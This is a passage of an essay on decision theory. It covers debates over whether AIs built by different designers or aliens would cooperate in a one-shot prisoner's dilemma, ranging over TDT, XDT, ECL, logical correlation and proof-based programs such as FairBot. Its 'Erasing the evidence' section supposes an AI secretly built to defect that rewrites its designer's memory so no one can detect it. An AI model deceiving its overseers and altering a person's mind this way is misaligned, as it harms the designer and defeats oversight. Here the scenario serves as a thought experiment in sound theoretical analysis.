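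This test shows less than Yudkowsky needs, because rocks marked "defect" would also produce three mutual defections, even though a rock's label isn't linked with anyone's choice. Whether a player should treat his own choice as linked with the others' depends on how he predicts theirs. If he expects them to defect because 14 of Hofstadter's 20 friends did, he can keep that expectation whatever he decides. But if he expects it because he has worked out that defecting is right and assumes the others will too, he would have expected cooperation had he reached the opposite conclusion.

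Dai's argument was of the latter kind, so Yudkowsky's objection seems right. If a designer predicts the other's choice from the fact that all good reasoners will agree, he can't ignore that fact when making his own choice. But this doesn't show how closely the two designers' choices are linked, and with these payoffs the link has to be greater than 1/3.

According to Yudkowsky, a TDT agent cooperates if and only if choosing "cooperate" as the output of its reasoning makes the other's cooperation sufficiently more likely, given the payoffs. This is the condition p − q > 1/3 again, with both probabilities calculated from the logical consequences of the choice. Two TDT agents meet it if they have common knowledge that both are TDT agents, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. A TDT agent defects against a different kind of agent whose choice doesn't depend on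 its own, and against another TDT agent that mistakenly thinks it is facing such an opponent.

It would also defect if the other designer had probably thought he could get away with an exception. Suppose it gives this probability x, and is otherwise sure that it faces a TDT agent reasoning as it does. Then p is 1 − x and q is 0, so it cooperates only if x is below 2/3. An exception therefore gains something only if other AIs think exceptions are rarer than that. For this reason, Yudkowsky held that a designer never needs to add one. An ordinary TDT agent would work out for itself when it ought to defect.

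Dai had argued that no such agent could exist. If both designers leave TDT in place because they trust their AIs to defect anyway, both AIs run TDT and would cooperate if they knew this. Dai dropped the objection after realising that an AI that doesn't know who built its opponent can have good reason to doubt that the opponent runs TDT.

Nesov thought that knowing another player exists is enough to create some logical dependence between the two, and that knowing the player well only gives an agent more information to use. But he didn't think two TDT agents would automatically cooperate even if both knew they were TDT agents, partly because they might randomise and end up bargaining over the probabilities.

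Dai and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how human designers are likely to behave. Dai thought people often face games in which everyone does what is individually best and ends up worse off. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one true one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs counted in descendants, that any human had ever faced, though he admitted the question was rigged. He pointed out that people feel temptation but also have a sense of honour that can hold when nobody is looking. But he didn't want to build that sense of honour into an AI's decision procedure. An honourable person may cooperate whether or not the other player's choice depends on it, and a TDT agent would then defect.

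### The designer with a brain lesion

Dai tried to refute the case for cooperation with an example. Suppose that skilled designers all choose to cooperate, but one of them gets a brain lesion that makes him defect without knowing it and leaves his skill at building AIs unaffected. He would take everyone else's money, and if he also built his AI to defect, it would take over the world. Dai thought this outcome absurd enough to show that cooperating couldn't be the winning choice.

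One participant replied that the man with the lesion was lucky. A healthy designer couldn't copy his success by giving himself a lesion on purpose, because that would be a decision to defect, and other designers who reasoned the same way would make it too. Yudkowsky added that the trick works only if the lesion is rare and unpredictable. If enough designers had one, TDT agents would expect it and defect against one another.

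Let ε be the share of designers with an undetectable lesion, and suppose that the healthy ones build AIs that cooperate. Each healthy designer can expect 3(1 − ε), while each designer with a lesion can expect 4(1 − ε) + ε, which is exactly 1 more. But if the healthy designers' choices are linked and one decides to defect, the others defect too, and they all get 1. Cooperating is better for them as long as ε is below 2/3. So the example shows that an unlinked defector does better than the cooperators around him, but not that a linked designer could do better by defecting. Dai later accepted that the example wasn't a sufficient refutation.

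The threat of taking over the world changes the game. If each of two designers wanted only to finish ahead of the other, mutual cooperation would be no better for them than mutual defection, so there would be no prisoner's dilemma. Dai made the point better by arguing that defectors might use their gains to acquire still more resources, so that even a single defector could end up with everything. Cooperation would then be safe only if almost nobody defected. This is a serious concern for AIs that share a world, but not for AIs in different universes, because a defector in one universe can't use its gains to take anything in another.

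### Erasing the evidence

A lesion is an accident, so Dai next imagined somebody who defects on purpose. Suppose that Yudkowsky is right and convinces everyone except Dai, who is too stupid to see it. Yudkowsky's followers build TDT agents. Dai pretends to be one of them but secretly builds an AI that is like TDT except that it defects in the prisoner's dilemma. In this scenario he and Yudkowsky never argued about it, so there is no record of his real views. His AI then alters his brain so that he believes he built an ordinary TDT agent, which removes the last evidence. His AI goes on to beat all the others. Dai asked why he should change his mind instead of winning.

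He noticed that this was much like the lesion case, but thought it far more likely to happen, since somebody was bound to share his intuition and resist persuasion.

Erasing the evidence hides the plan from anyone who inspects the AI or questions its designer, but others can still predict that some designers will think of it. Yudkowsky had already asked why other AIs would expect anybody to have built a cooperator if building a defector was the smart thing to do. Their willingness to cooperate depends on how many secret defectors they expect, and if Dai's reasoning persuades him, it may persuade other designers too.

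Suppose a share k of designers reason exactly as Dai does, and so all make the same choice, while the rest build TDT agents that know k. If the like-minded designers all defect in secret, the TDT agents cooperate as long as k is below 2/3, and each secret defector gets an average payoff of 4(1 − k) + k, or 4 − 3k. If the like-minded designers build honest TDT agents instead, everyone gets 3. Secret defection is therefore better only if k is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the secret defectors do better than the TDT agents they exploit, but worse than if they had all been honest. Above 2/3, the TDT agents stop cooperating and everyone gets 1.

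A designer whose reasoning is rare can expect almost 4, and under TDT's own condition he should defect, so Yudkowsky can't rule out successful secret defection in general. But the plan works only if the designer's reasoning is rare, and Dai originally argued that every skilled designer would reason this way. If that were true, k would be close to 1 and the designer would gain nothing from the plan.

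### The agent that rewrites itself at 7am

Yudkowsky also argued that agents with many different starting points would end up adopting something like TDT. For example, a CDT agent might be able to rewrite its own code at 7am and expect to face Newcomb's problem later that day. If the predictor will look at its code after 7am, rewriting itself to leave the thousand dollars will cause the predictor to put in the million. Causal decision theorists don't object to this. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that somebody who can commit, before the prediction, to leaving the thousand should do so, if the commitment effectively turns their later self into an automaton that carries out the plan.

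But the agent still follows CDT when it decides how to rewrite itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, CDT counts only causal dependence, and nothing done at 7am can affect an earlier inspection. If the predictor read the code at 6:59, the agent has no causal reason to leave the thousand behind. Yudkowsky concluded that it would adopt TDT for decisions in which somebody looked at its code after 7am and keep CDT for the rest. A CDT agent has no way to conclude that it should have been using TDT all along, whenever the predictor looked, as common sense would suggest.

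Neither AI can see the other's code in the prisoner's dilemma that ends Omega's contest, so Dai denied that a CDT agent expecting that game would turn into a TDT agent. The agent would have no trustworthy way to show that it had changed, so the other AI would have to treat it the same either way, and becoming willing to cooperate could only lower its payoff. Dai expected it to turn into an XDT agent instead, which would handle Newcomb's problem but still defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

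Yudkowsky answered that the other AI might already know or guess the agent's code, in which case its choice could depend on what the agent turned into. He compared holding the other AI's choice constant to holding the contents of the boxes constant in Newcomb's problem, which assumes the answer. Dai replied that this was TDT reasoning, which the agent wouldn't yet accept. He had also specified that the AIs couldn't guess each other's code.

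Yudkowsky agreed that a pure CDT agent would never become a pure TDT agent. It would cooperate only if somebody looked at its code after it had rewritten itself. He said even a guess based on how common different kinds of agents are would count as information from before 7am, because those frequencies were already settled by then. He and Dai differed on this point mostly over what to call the rewritten agent. The table compares that agent with one that has always followed TDT.

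| Situation | CDT agent that rewrote itself at 7am | TDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor in Newcomb's problem reads its code after 7am | Leaves the thousand | Leaves the thousand |
| A predictor in Newcomb's problem read its code at 6:59 | Takes the thousand | Leaves the thousand |
| The other player in a prisoner's dilemma reads its code after 7am and cooperates only if it would | Cooperates | Cooperates |
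| The other player never sees its code and only considers what such agents usually do | Defects | Cooperates if the link is strong enough |

The final game of Omega's contest is the situation in the last row. If human designers were pure CDT agents, they would build AIs that defect, and Dai would be right about the outcome. Yudkowsky replied that people aren't pure CDT agents, since at high enough stakes they feel at least some pull towards leaving the thousand in Newcomb's problem. He thought anyone who took the trouble to invent TDT would be foolish to restrict it to inspections after a certain time. This argument appeals to good sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that such considerations are hard to formalise.

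Dai suspected one could prove more generally that a CDT agent would not turn itself into a TDT agent so long as it gave any probability to meeting somebody who couldn't guess its code, though what it became would approach TDT as that probability fell to zero. He also observed that an XDT agent does at least as well as a TDT agent in the same world if nobody can tell them apart, but that agents in a world full of XDT agents do worse than agents in a world full of TDT agents. With the payoffs used here, each agent gets 1 in the XDT world and 3 in the TDT world. A designer who chooses only for himself will care more about the first comparison, while one who thinks he is choosing for everyone who reasons like him will care more about the second.

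### How strong the link is

Yudkowsky rejected Dai's premise that the designers decide independently. Dai came to accept that two human players might cooperate, though he still thought it unlikely. He also agreed that TDT agents should cooperate within a group if they all know that a large enough share of it runs TDT. But he still rejected Yudkowsky's assumption that designers who have never met reason similarly enough for that share of their agents to run TDT. Whether they do depends partly on what kinds of designers there are, which is even harder to estimate when some of them are aliens.

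Dai never proved that two designers who follow the same argument are independent, and Yudkowsky never proved that they are linked closely enough to make cooperation worthwhile. After about a hundred comments, a participant writing as cousin_it complained that the problem wouldn't stay solved and urged them to formalise it. Dai thought cousin_it might be right, but admitted to being lazy and tried once more to argue in words.

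Formalising it would have been difficult because nobody knew how to measure a logical correlation. Dai's post had assumed that the AI had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would estimate the logical consequences of each choice. He later pointed out that it was unclear how to assign a probability even to a single unproved mathematical statement, let alone how to calculate the correlation between two agents that are neither identical nor provably equivalent. Yudkowsky replied that people reason about logical uncertainty all the time, apparently with good results, and that Newcomb's problem and similar problems already involve such reasoning. But he acknowledged that he had no formal theory of logical uncertainty.

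Dai gave an example of how much could depend on the missing theory. Two similar but not identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, and the one that moves second has enough extra computing power to simulate the first exactly. Once it knows the first player's move, there is no uncertainty left and so, apparently, no correlation, which means it should defect. The first player expects this and defects too, so the second player's extra computing power leaves them both worse off. Nesov questioned whether the second player would need an exact simulation, since it could prove general facts about the first player's program instead. Dai answered that in his version of UDT the agent doesn't choose whether to simulate. The intuition subroutine determines that, and the agent doesn't optimise the subroutine. He added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

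## An AI built by unknown aliens

Dai also raised a harder case than that of two human designers, in which an AI built on Earth meets a paperclip AI designed by a long-lost alien race, and neither can prove to the other what code it runs. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asked whether anyone wouldn't program the human AI to defect. Yudkowsky answered, as he had for the two human designers, that a TDT agent needs no such exception. Another participant wouldn't want the human AI to defect, expecting that other makers of friendly AIs would make the same choice and that the paperclip AI would know what such people generally do and act accordingly.

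In that last answer, the paperclip AI knows a lot about human designers. Dai had assumed that neither AI could predict the other's makers, in which case each can only estimate how common the various kinds of AI are.

### The share of AI-builders who follow TDT

Dai gave an argument in eleven steps for what a TDT agent would conclude:

1. TDT can't have arisen by evolution.
2. Until a few years earlier, almost everyone on Earth followed some other decision theory, which defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.
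3. Some people might switch to TDT on learning about it, if human brains are flexible enough and if whatever people use to choose between decision theories favours it.
4. If a large enough share of an identifiable group switches, and everyone knows the share, the members who follow TDT should cooperate within the group.
5. That share has to be larger if the remaining defectors can do more damage.
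6. Only evidence can settle how many skilled AI designers would switch, but it is unlikely to be nearly all of them.
7. Designers who follow TDT build TDT agents, and other designers build something else.
8. A TDT agent that can't tell which other AIs run TDT cooperates when the possible gains are large compared with the damage from defectors, and defects otherwise.
9. Other AIs therefore do better than TDT agents, though the damage to TDT agents is limited.
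10. A TDT agent cooperates whatever the payoffs only if it is sure that all AIs run TDT.
11. An alien AI runs TDT if and only if its creator did. A TDT agent that knows nothing about the creator must estimate what share of the universe's AI-builders follow TDT. Dai saw no reason for evolution to produce minds that would adopt TDT on discovering it, so he thought the share was low and the agent would probably defect.

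One participant accepted steps 3 to 9, so the remaining dispute is over the claims about evolution and the conclusion about aliens that Dai drew from them.

Another suggestion in the discussion was to start with a simpler problem, in which someone draws two AIs at random from a mixture of CDT and TDT agents whose proportions everyone knows. The earlier threshold for conditional cooperators applies here too, so the TDT agents should cooperate if their share of the population, t, is above 1/3.

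An AI facing aliens doesn't know t, the share of AIs that run TDT. But if all TDT agents have the same beliefs about t, and know that they do, they can use its expected value. Suppose they consider only two possibilities. In one, nearly every species arrives at TDT and 95 per cent of AIs run it. In the other, only 5 per cent of AIs do. The expected value exceeds the 1/3 needed for cooperation if the first possibility has a probability above about 0.31. If the other agent's cooperation were worth ten times what an agent gives up by cooperating, a probability of 0.06 would be enough. So a TDT agent could think that Dai was probably right about aliens and still cooperate with them.

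A TDT agent's own existence is also evidence about how common TDT is. Suppose that, before considering its own case, the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the possibility that 95 per cent of AIs run TDT, and 0.9 to the possibility that only 5 per cent do. A randomly chosen AI is nineteen times as likely to run TDT in the first case, so the agent's discovery that it runs TDT raises the probability of that case to 0.68. However, the agent probably knows more about Earth than this. If its designers were a small minority there and most others would have built something else, then Earth looks like an example of Dai's view rather than Yudkowsky's.

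### Whether species reason alike

Yudkowsky agreed that evolution wouldn't produce TDT. He thought the theory was too elegant for that, and he pointed out that evolution adapts organisms to events that happen many times. Our ancestors hardly ever faced a one-shot dilemma with no later consequences. But he didn't think this made TDT rare among AI-builders, because he expected people to choose an AI's decision theory using their intuitions about logic and causation, which don't depend on having faced such dilemmas.

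He also held that for a certain class of problems, TDT is the only theory an agent would keep after examining its own reasoning. Minds with many different starting points should therefore end up with it. But he had conceded that pure CDT agents are an exception, so the aliens would need to start with something closer to human common sense. Dai could find no evolutionary reason for skilled designers to have minds that would switch to TDT, and he thought that if they all did, it would be by luck.

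An observer of Yudkowsky's imagined series of interstellar transactions can calculate how quickly the results should persuade them that different species reason alike. Suppose the observer initially gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that all civilisations follow the same reasoning and build AIs that cooperate. The alternative is that each AI independently has an even chance of cooperating or defecting. Both AIs would then cooperate in only a quarter of the games, so three mutual cooperations in a row are 64 times as likely under the first hypothesis. After seeing them, the observer should raise its probability to about 0.88.

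Three mutual defections would be just as good evidence that all civilisations follow reasoning that leads to defection. The series can therefore show that different species agree, but Yudkowsky's argument requires them to agree on cooperating. Nobody has yet observed even one such transaction. An AI whose counterpart lives in another universe could at best observe civilisations in its own universe and hope they were typical.

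Yudkowsky argued that if species don't reason alike, most AIs would cooperate or defect for all sorts of reasons, and the few TDT agents would correctly defect. He therefore thought that a designer should build a TDT agent whether or not species reason alike.

Proponents of ECL have since made a more modest argument for convergence. If there is one objectively correct way to reason, minds should tend to approach it, and even if there isn't, successful minds should resemble one another because they use methods that work. These proponents conclude only that some agents will accept cooperation with a copy and follow the argument from there to agents in other universes, and they acknowledge that others dispute this. However, when code stays hidden, agents that defect against cooperators do best, so the successful agents might be defectors instead. Dai himself later listed, as one of six possibilities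 in metaethics, that most advanced species discover the same facts about what to value and perhaps also about which decision theory to use.

Dai's seventh step assumes that designers get the decision theory they intended. Recent evidence from machine learning gives some reason to doubt this. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 favoured CDT more after training in games against its twin. The training used reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards some of a model's outputs. The paper describes the result as an initial demonstration and calls for measurements in more realistic settings.

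Ordinary reinforcement learning could have this effect even when both players are the same model. Suppose two copies each cooperate with probability c, with their moves drawn independently. A copy averages 3c when it cooperates and 1 + 3c when it defects. Training that rewards each move according to its own results will therefore encourage defection until both copies always defect and get 1 each. If aliens also trained their AIs this way, their AIs might all converge on defecting, whatever decision theory the designers held.

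### Undecided designers

Dai then proposed a model in which a designer might do better not to build a TDT agent, even if TDT agents were common. It has these kinds of builders:

- In a type A species, Yudkowsky's view is obvious to everybody, and they build TDT agents.
- In a type B species, Dai's view is obvious to everybody, and they build XDT agents, or CDT agents that rewrite themselves as XDT agents. In this model, an XDT agent behaves like a TDT agent except that it always defects in the prisoner's dilemma.
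- In a type C species, individuals disagree. Some have no strong intuition or want to settle the matter by a formal method. Dai called these individuals type D. He placed humans in type C, and himself and the others in the discussion in type D.

For the calculation, type C designers who firmly share Yudkowsky's view can count as type A, and those who firmly share Dai's can count as type B. The results are exact under four assumptions: no AI can see another's code or tell who built it, the proportions are common knowledge among all the AIs, all type D designers make the same choice, and all TDT agents make the same choice, whoever built them.

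Suppose that 50 per cent of AIs come from type A, 45 per cent from type B and 5 per cent from type D. If the type D designers build TDT agents, 55 per cent of AIs run TDT. That is above 1/3, so they cooperate and each gets 3 × 0.55 = 1.65. If the type D designers build XDT agents instead, 50 per cent of AIs run TDT and still cooperate. Each XDT agent gets 1 for defecting plus 3 × 0.5 from the cooperators it meets, or 2.5 in total, so the type D designers do better with XDT.

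Now suppose that only 30 per cent of the AIs come from type A designers, 65 per cent from type B and 5 per cent from type D. If the type D designers don't build TDT agents, too few AIs run TDT for cooperation to be worthwhile, so every AI defects and gets 1. If the type D designers do build TDT agents, the share running TDT rises to 35 per cent. The TDT agents then cooperate and get 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 each, so TDT is the better choice.

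| Share of AIs from types A, B and D | Type D builds | TDT agents | Type A's AIs get | Type B's AIs get | Type D's AIs get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 45%, 5% | TDT | Cooperate | 1.65 | 2.65 | 1.65 |
| 50%, 45%, 5% | XDT | Cooperate | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 30%, 65%, 5% | TDT | Cooperate | 1.05 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| 30%, 65%, 5% | XDT | Defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second population, type B gains most from the type D designers' choice. Its AIs go from 1 to 2.05 without giving anything up, while the AIs whose cooperation makes this possible gain only 0.05.

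Let a be the share of AIs from type A and d the share from type D. If a is above 1/3, the TDT agents will cooperate whatever the type D designers build. Building TDT is then worth 3(a + d) to the type D designers and building XDT is worth 1 + 3a, so XDT is better unless d is also above 1/3. If a is below 1/3 but a + d is above it, AIs cooperate only if the type D designers build TDT, and TDT is better. If a + d is below 1/3, every AI defects and the choice makes no difference.

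When type D designers are rare, they are unlikely to decide the outcome. Suppose that d is 0.05 and that they consider every value of a from 0 to 0.95 equally likely. The chance that they decide the outcome is about 5 per cent, and even then they gain only 0.075 on average by building TDT. The chance that a is above 1/3 is about 65 per cent, and in that case they lose 0.85 by building TDT. This supports Dai's view that XDT is clearly better if type D designers are rare. Since nobody knows the real proportions, he suggested building an AI that would first estimate them and then decide which kind of agent to become.

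In the first population, a TDT agent is right to cooperate even though its type D designer would have done better to build something else, because the two choices are linked to different groups. The agent's choice is linked to that of every other TDT agent, and TDT agents make up 55 per cent of AIs. If they all defected, the agent would get 1 instead of 1.65. The designer's choice is linked only to those of other type D designers, who account for 5 per cent. If they all switched to XDT, the AIs from type A would still cooperate. A designer therefore can't work out what to build just by asking what a TDT agent would do in the game.

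A TDT agent might sometimes take this into account. Suppose it knows a type D designer built it, and works out that only other AIs with the same origin would defect if it did. It would then defect and get 2.5 without being an XDT agent, and Yudkowsky would be right that designers never need to add an exception. The model rules this case out by assuming that all TDT agents choose alike. Whether real TDT agents would choose alike depends on whether knowing who built them makes them reason differently, and TDT, as Yudkowsky described it, gives no exact way to tell.

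Dai noticed another way his groups might not be separate. Intuitions come from unconscious mental computations, which may resemble the explicit reasoning of type D designers. Suppose there is a probability λ that if the type D designers chose XDT, type A would have chosen it too. In the first population, XDT would then be worth 2.5 − 1.5λ on average, compared with 1.65 for TDT, so XDT is better if λ is below about 0.57. Dai thought any such link would be imperfect and that his argument would still apply to some extent.

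### One causal agent among ninety-nine logical ones

The model puzzled Dai. If some designers build TDT agents and others build XDT agents, those who build XDT will win, so he found it hard to see how XDT could be the wrong choice. He later posed a version without designers. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas between 99 agents that follow logical decision theory (LDT) and one CDT agent, none of which knows another's code. The LDT agents all cooperate, because if one defected they all would. The CDT agent defects against all of them.

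To make the comparison fairer, Yudkowsky has an LDT agent and a CDT agent take turns playing the same tournament against 98 LDT agents. With the payoffs used here, the LDT agent gets 294 and the CDT agent gets 392. This counts against the claim that LDT does at least as well as CDT on every problem that CDT handles fairly, and better on others.

One reply is that CDT itself isn't the reason the CDT agent gets 392. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called LDT-Prime, whose algorithm differs slightly from that of the other LDT agents, so that it no longer sees its choice as tied to theirs. It would also defect and get 392, and unlike the CDT agent, it would do well in Newcomb's problem. The type D designers get the same advantage from XDT, and in both cases it depends on the agent being rare. If all 98 opponents were CDT agents or defecting LDT-Prime agents, each would get 98.

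His other reply is that the two agents don't face the same challenge. He compares it to finding a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if and only if the LDT algorithm would pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the bill, while the CDT agent takes it and scolds the LDT agent for passing up money that anyone could have had. From the LDT agent's point of view, Omega has attached a terrible consequence to its choice but not to the CDT agent's. Similarly, 98 opponents in the tournament will mirror an LDT agent but not a CDT agent. In a comment on the piece, Jaime Sevilla Molina argued that LDT doesn't lose at all, because an agent in the LDT agents' position gets much more by cooperating than by defecting.

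This explains why the LDT agents should cooperate, but a designer choosing what to enter in the tournament would still prefer the CDT agent. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the orphanage case, taken at face value, refutes the general claim about fair problems. He also accepts that the tournament seems, in some sense, like a realistic situation in which a CDT agent could do better. This concession seems right, because the argument for LDT shows what an agent should do when others share its reasoning, and a designer who can make an agent that doesn't share it may have a good reason to do so.

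The exploiter also needs to know that it isn't one of the agents whose choices are linked. In a later discussion of the same puzzle, a commenter asked how a CDT agent could be certain that it was one, and suggested that it might have to avoid finding out otherwise. As with Buhler's Alice, an agent that is willing to act on such links should defect only if the probability that it is one of the linked agents is below 1/3.

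### From exact copies to aliens

Dai's model treats agents in the same group as perfectly linked and different groups as independent, but real minds differ by degrees. Proponents of ECL start with an exact copy, then consider a near-copy that differs only in the colour of its shoes. Shoe colour is unlikely to affect how anyone reasons about a prisoner's dilemma, so they would still expect the near-copy to make the same choice. They expect the link to weaken as the other agent differs in more important ways.

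A difference between two agents matters if it affects the reasoning that leads to the choice. Soares says that cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires only two copies of the part of a mind that makes this decision, which is much smaller than the whole mind. He gives the example of a stag hunt, in which both players do best if they hunt stag together, but each can safely hunt hare alone. Two quite different people can recognise the game, do the same short calculation and make the same choice. He contrasts this with asking each of them to draw a picture that would make a child laugh. They will probably draw different things, even if they are offered a bonus for matching, because each drawing depends on many personal details that the other person doesn't share.

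If Soares is right, how similar two minds are overall doesn't determine how closely their decisions are linked. A TDT agent built by aliens might share almost nothing with one built on Earth except the calculation that matters here, and their decisions could still be closely linked. An XDT agent could share all of a TDT agent's code apart from one exception for the prisoner's dilemma, and its choice would be independent of the TDT agent's. An overall measure of similarity would wrongly rank the XDT agent above the alien-built TDT agent.

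Cooperation also depends on how settled an agent's way of deciding is. Soares observes that people still torn between decision theories draw on much more of their personality and on whatever arguments they heard last. Their choices are therefore tied to those of fewer other agents. An AI that has settled on a simple rule could be linked much more strongly to an alien AI than the two AIs' undecided designers are to each other.

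Others think that even the logical links between humans are very weak. A commenter in a related discussion had never seen an argument about how the strength of such a link depends on how similar two agents are, and guessed that the link was negligible for any two people alive today. Dai has since said his best guess is that humans have minimal logical correlation with each other, and that logical decision theories therefore recommend much the same actions as CDT for them. In practice, he relies mostly on a mix of other views, including standard game theory and common-sense ethics.

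Neither side can measure the link between their decisions. Proponents of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) can't even be sure that functional decision theory (FDT) recommends cooperating with a near-copy, though they think FDT's defenders would want it to.

### Weak links to many agents

In a game between two AIs, a weak correlation between their decisions gives them no reason to cooperate unless the stakes are very unequal. ECL is an attempt to avoid this problem by considering very many agents at once.

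Proponents give the example of a population of a million agents, of whom 10,000, including the one deciding, share the same values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or split $3 equally among all million agents, who each spend their share on what they value. The deciding agent thinks its choice raises the probability that another agent will choose the same way by 0.002 if that agent shares its values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. If the deciding agent takes the dollar, its values get about $21, of which $20 comes from other agents that share them. If it splits the $3, its values get about $30, almost all of it from agents with different values.

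If all these links were half as strong, taking the dollar would return about $11 and splitting it would return about $15, so the agent should still split. Each link can be very weak as long as the population is large enough. But halving only the links to agents with different values, to 0.0005, reduces the return from splitting to about $15 and leaves the return from taking at $21, so the agent should take the dollar. In this example, splitting is the better choice only if the agent's influence over an agent with different values is at least about a third of its influence over one with the same values.

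The objection that unlike minds are barely linked therefore has only a partial answer. Large numbers of agents can make up for weak links, but not if the links weaken too quickly as minds become more different. Agents who share someone's values are often similar in other ways too, and may well include near-copies. Proponents acknowledge that it is highly contested how strong links to agents with different values are, relative to links to agents who share one's values. One proponent thinks this ratio is high enough for ECL to recommend cooperation, but proponents don't agree on a range for it.

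The agents most closely linked to us may also have the least to offer. Proponents mention near-copies of ourselves in other quantum branches, whom we might influence strongly. But these near-copies have much less power than a superintelligent AI, and they would probably do much of what we want anyway, because they already share most of our values. A superintelligence with different values could do far more for us, but we may have very little influence over it.

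How confident an agent can be that its choice matters also depends on what a weak link means. It could mean a small but definite effect on the probability of each agent's choice, in which case many small effects add up, or a small chance of a complete link with each agent. Oesterheld compares the second case to drawing from a box of a million balls, where each draw has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, independently of the others. One can be almost certain that the box contains many blue balls. But if the decision is linked either with all the agents or, far more probably, with none, the agent is acting on a small chance that its choice matters to any of them. Proponents accept that this would resemble Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff overrides everything else. They think it applies mainly to people who are almost certain of CDT.

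### Links that an agent can't use

Even if two agents' choices are linked, one may not be able to use the link to get what it wants. A person deciding what sort of AI to build has very different options from a superintelligent AI that already controls a galaxy. Lukas Finnveden discusses this problem in "Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?" (2023). The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists the piece in its *Overview* among work on ECL. Some of that work took place at CLR, though ECL isn't currently one of the centre's priorities.

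One proposal is to describe the options more abstractly. Proponents of ECL imagine three agents who know that they reason alike. Each can help one of the others, but not the one who can help her. One of them must choose between clapping her hands and doing nothing. If she thinks of clapping as giving money away and of doing nothing as keeping it, she faces the same choice as the others, and her giving is evidence that they give too. Similarly, a human and an alien AI might both have to choose whether to commit to promoting the values of other agents that cooperate in this way, though they could carry out that commitment through completely different actions.

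Agents can describe their options in many ways. If an AI thinks of its choice as "whether to spend resources on something I don't value" and a human thinks of hers as "whether to join a cooperative arrangement", their decisions might not be linked. They might also disagree about what counts as doing nothing. Proponents say that in some unpublished work, these differences are considered serious enough to make ECL irrelevant. The proponents themselves think the differences only reduce its expected value, because many kinds of agents would naturally come up with the idea of a general commitment to cooperate. This is another argument from convergence, and it requires agents to converge on a framing of the decision as well as on a decision theory.

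A link can also run mainly in one direction. Suppose that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, but not the other way round. Proponents suggest that Alice should help Charlie, the agent who influences her, because this makes it more likely that Bob will help the agent who influences him, which is Alice. If she instead helps Bob because she influences him, and Bob reasons as she does, he will help Charlie and she will get nothing from him. An agent can therefore strongly influence another and still have no reason to help that agent in particular.

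Even when two agents reason alike, a difference in knowledge can stop one agent's decision from being evidence about the other's. A distant superintelligence might know so much about humans that it already regards their choices as settled. Its own decisions would then give it no evidence about what humans do, so it would have no acausal reason to help them. Proponents think updateless agents might avoid this problem. They also suggest that an agent may need to commit early to cooperating, because its influence over others could shrink as it learns more about them.

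## How one agent could come to know another

The AIs in Dai's arguments can't see each other's code, so each has reason to cooperate only if it thinks the other reasons the same way. An agent that can find out how a particular counterpart decides can instead make its own choice depend on what the counterpart would do, and the counterpart can do the same. How well this works depends on whether the agents can read each other's programs, run them, or only learn how similar they are.

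### Programs that recognise copies

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game between the friendly AI and the paperclip AI. Alice and Bob each submit a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a **program equilibrium** as a pair of programs where neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same.

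Even a follower of CDT can cooperate in this game, because what Alice writes affects what Bob's program does. The simplest program that achieves this cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both people submit it, each gets 3. Anyone who submits something else will face a defector and get at most 1. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each published this solution in the 1980s. But Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, points out that the two programs would therefore have defected against each other. Adding a comment to one copy is enough to end cooperation. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of each one in advance. Designers in different universes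 have no way to agree on the exact text of a program.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result about which outcomes an equilibrium can support. Programs that compare code can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could get if the other tried to minimize its payoff. Reading each other's code therefore makes deals possible but doesn't determine which one the AIs make. In their game, the minimum is 1, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible. The friendly AI could also always cooperate while the paperclip AI cooperates half the time, which would give the friendly AI 1.5 and the paperclip AI 3.5.

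### Programs that look for a proof

FairBot, the program Barasz and colleagues used to show that cooperation doesn't require identical code, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, rather than comparing texts. If it finds a proof, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. The proof has to follow from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about what programs do. If those axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

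Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it might seem that both would fail to find a proof and defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

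The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S. This is surprising because the first statement seems harmless whatever S is. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. A system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

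Suppose that two people have written FairBot differently. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof that LaVictoire and colleagues give goes as follows:

1. The second program cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true. This follows from the program's code, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
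2. For the same reason, Peano arithmetic can prove that if B is provable, A is true.
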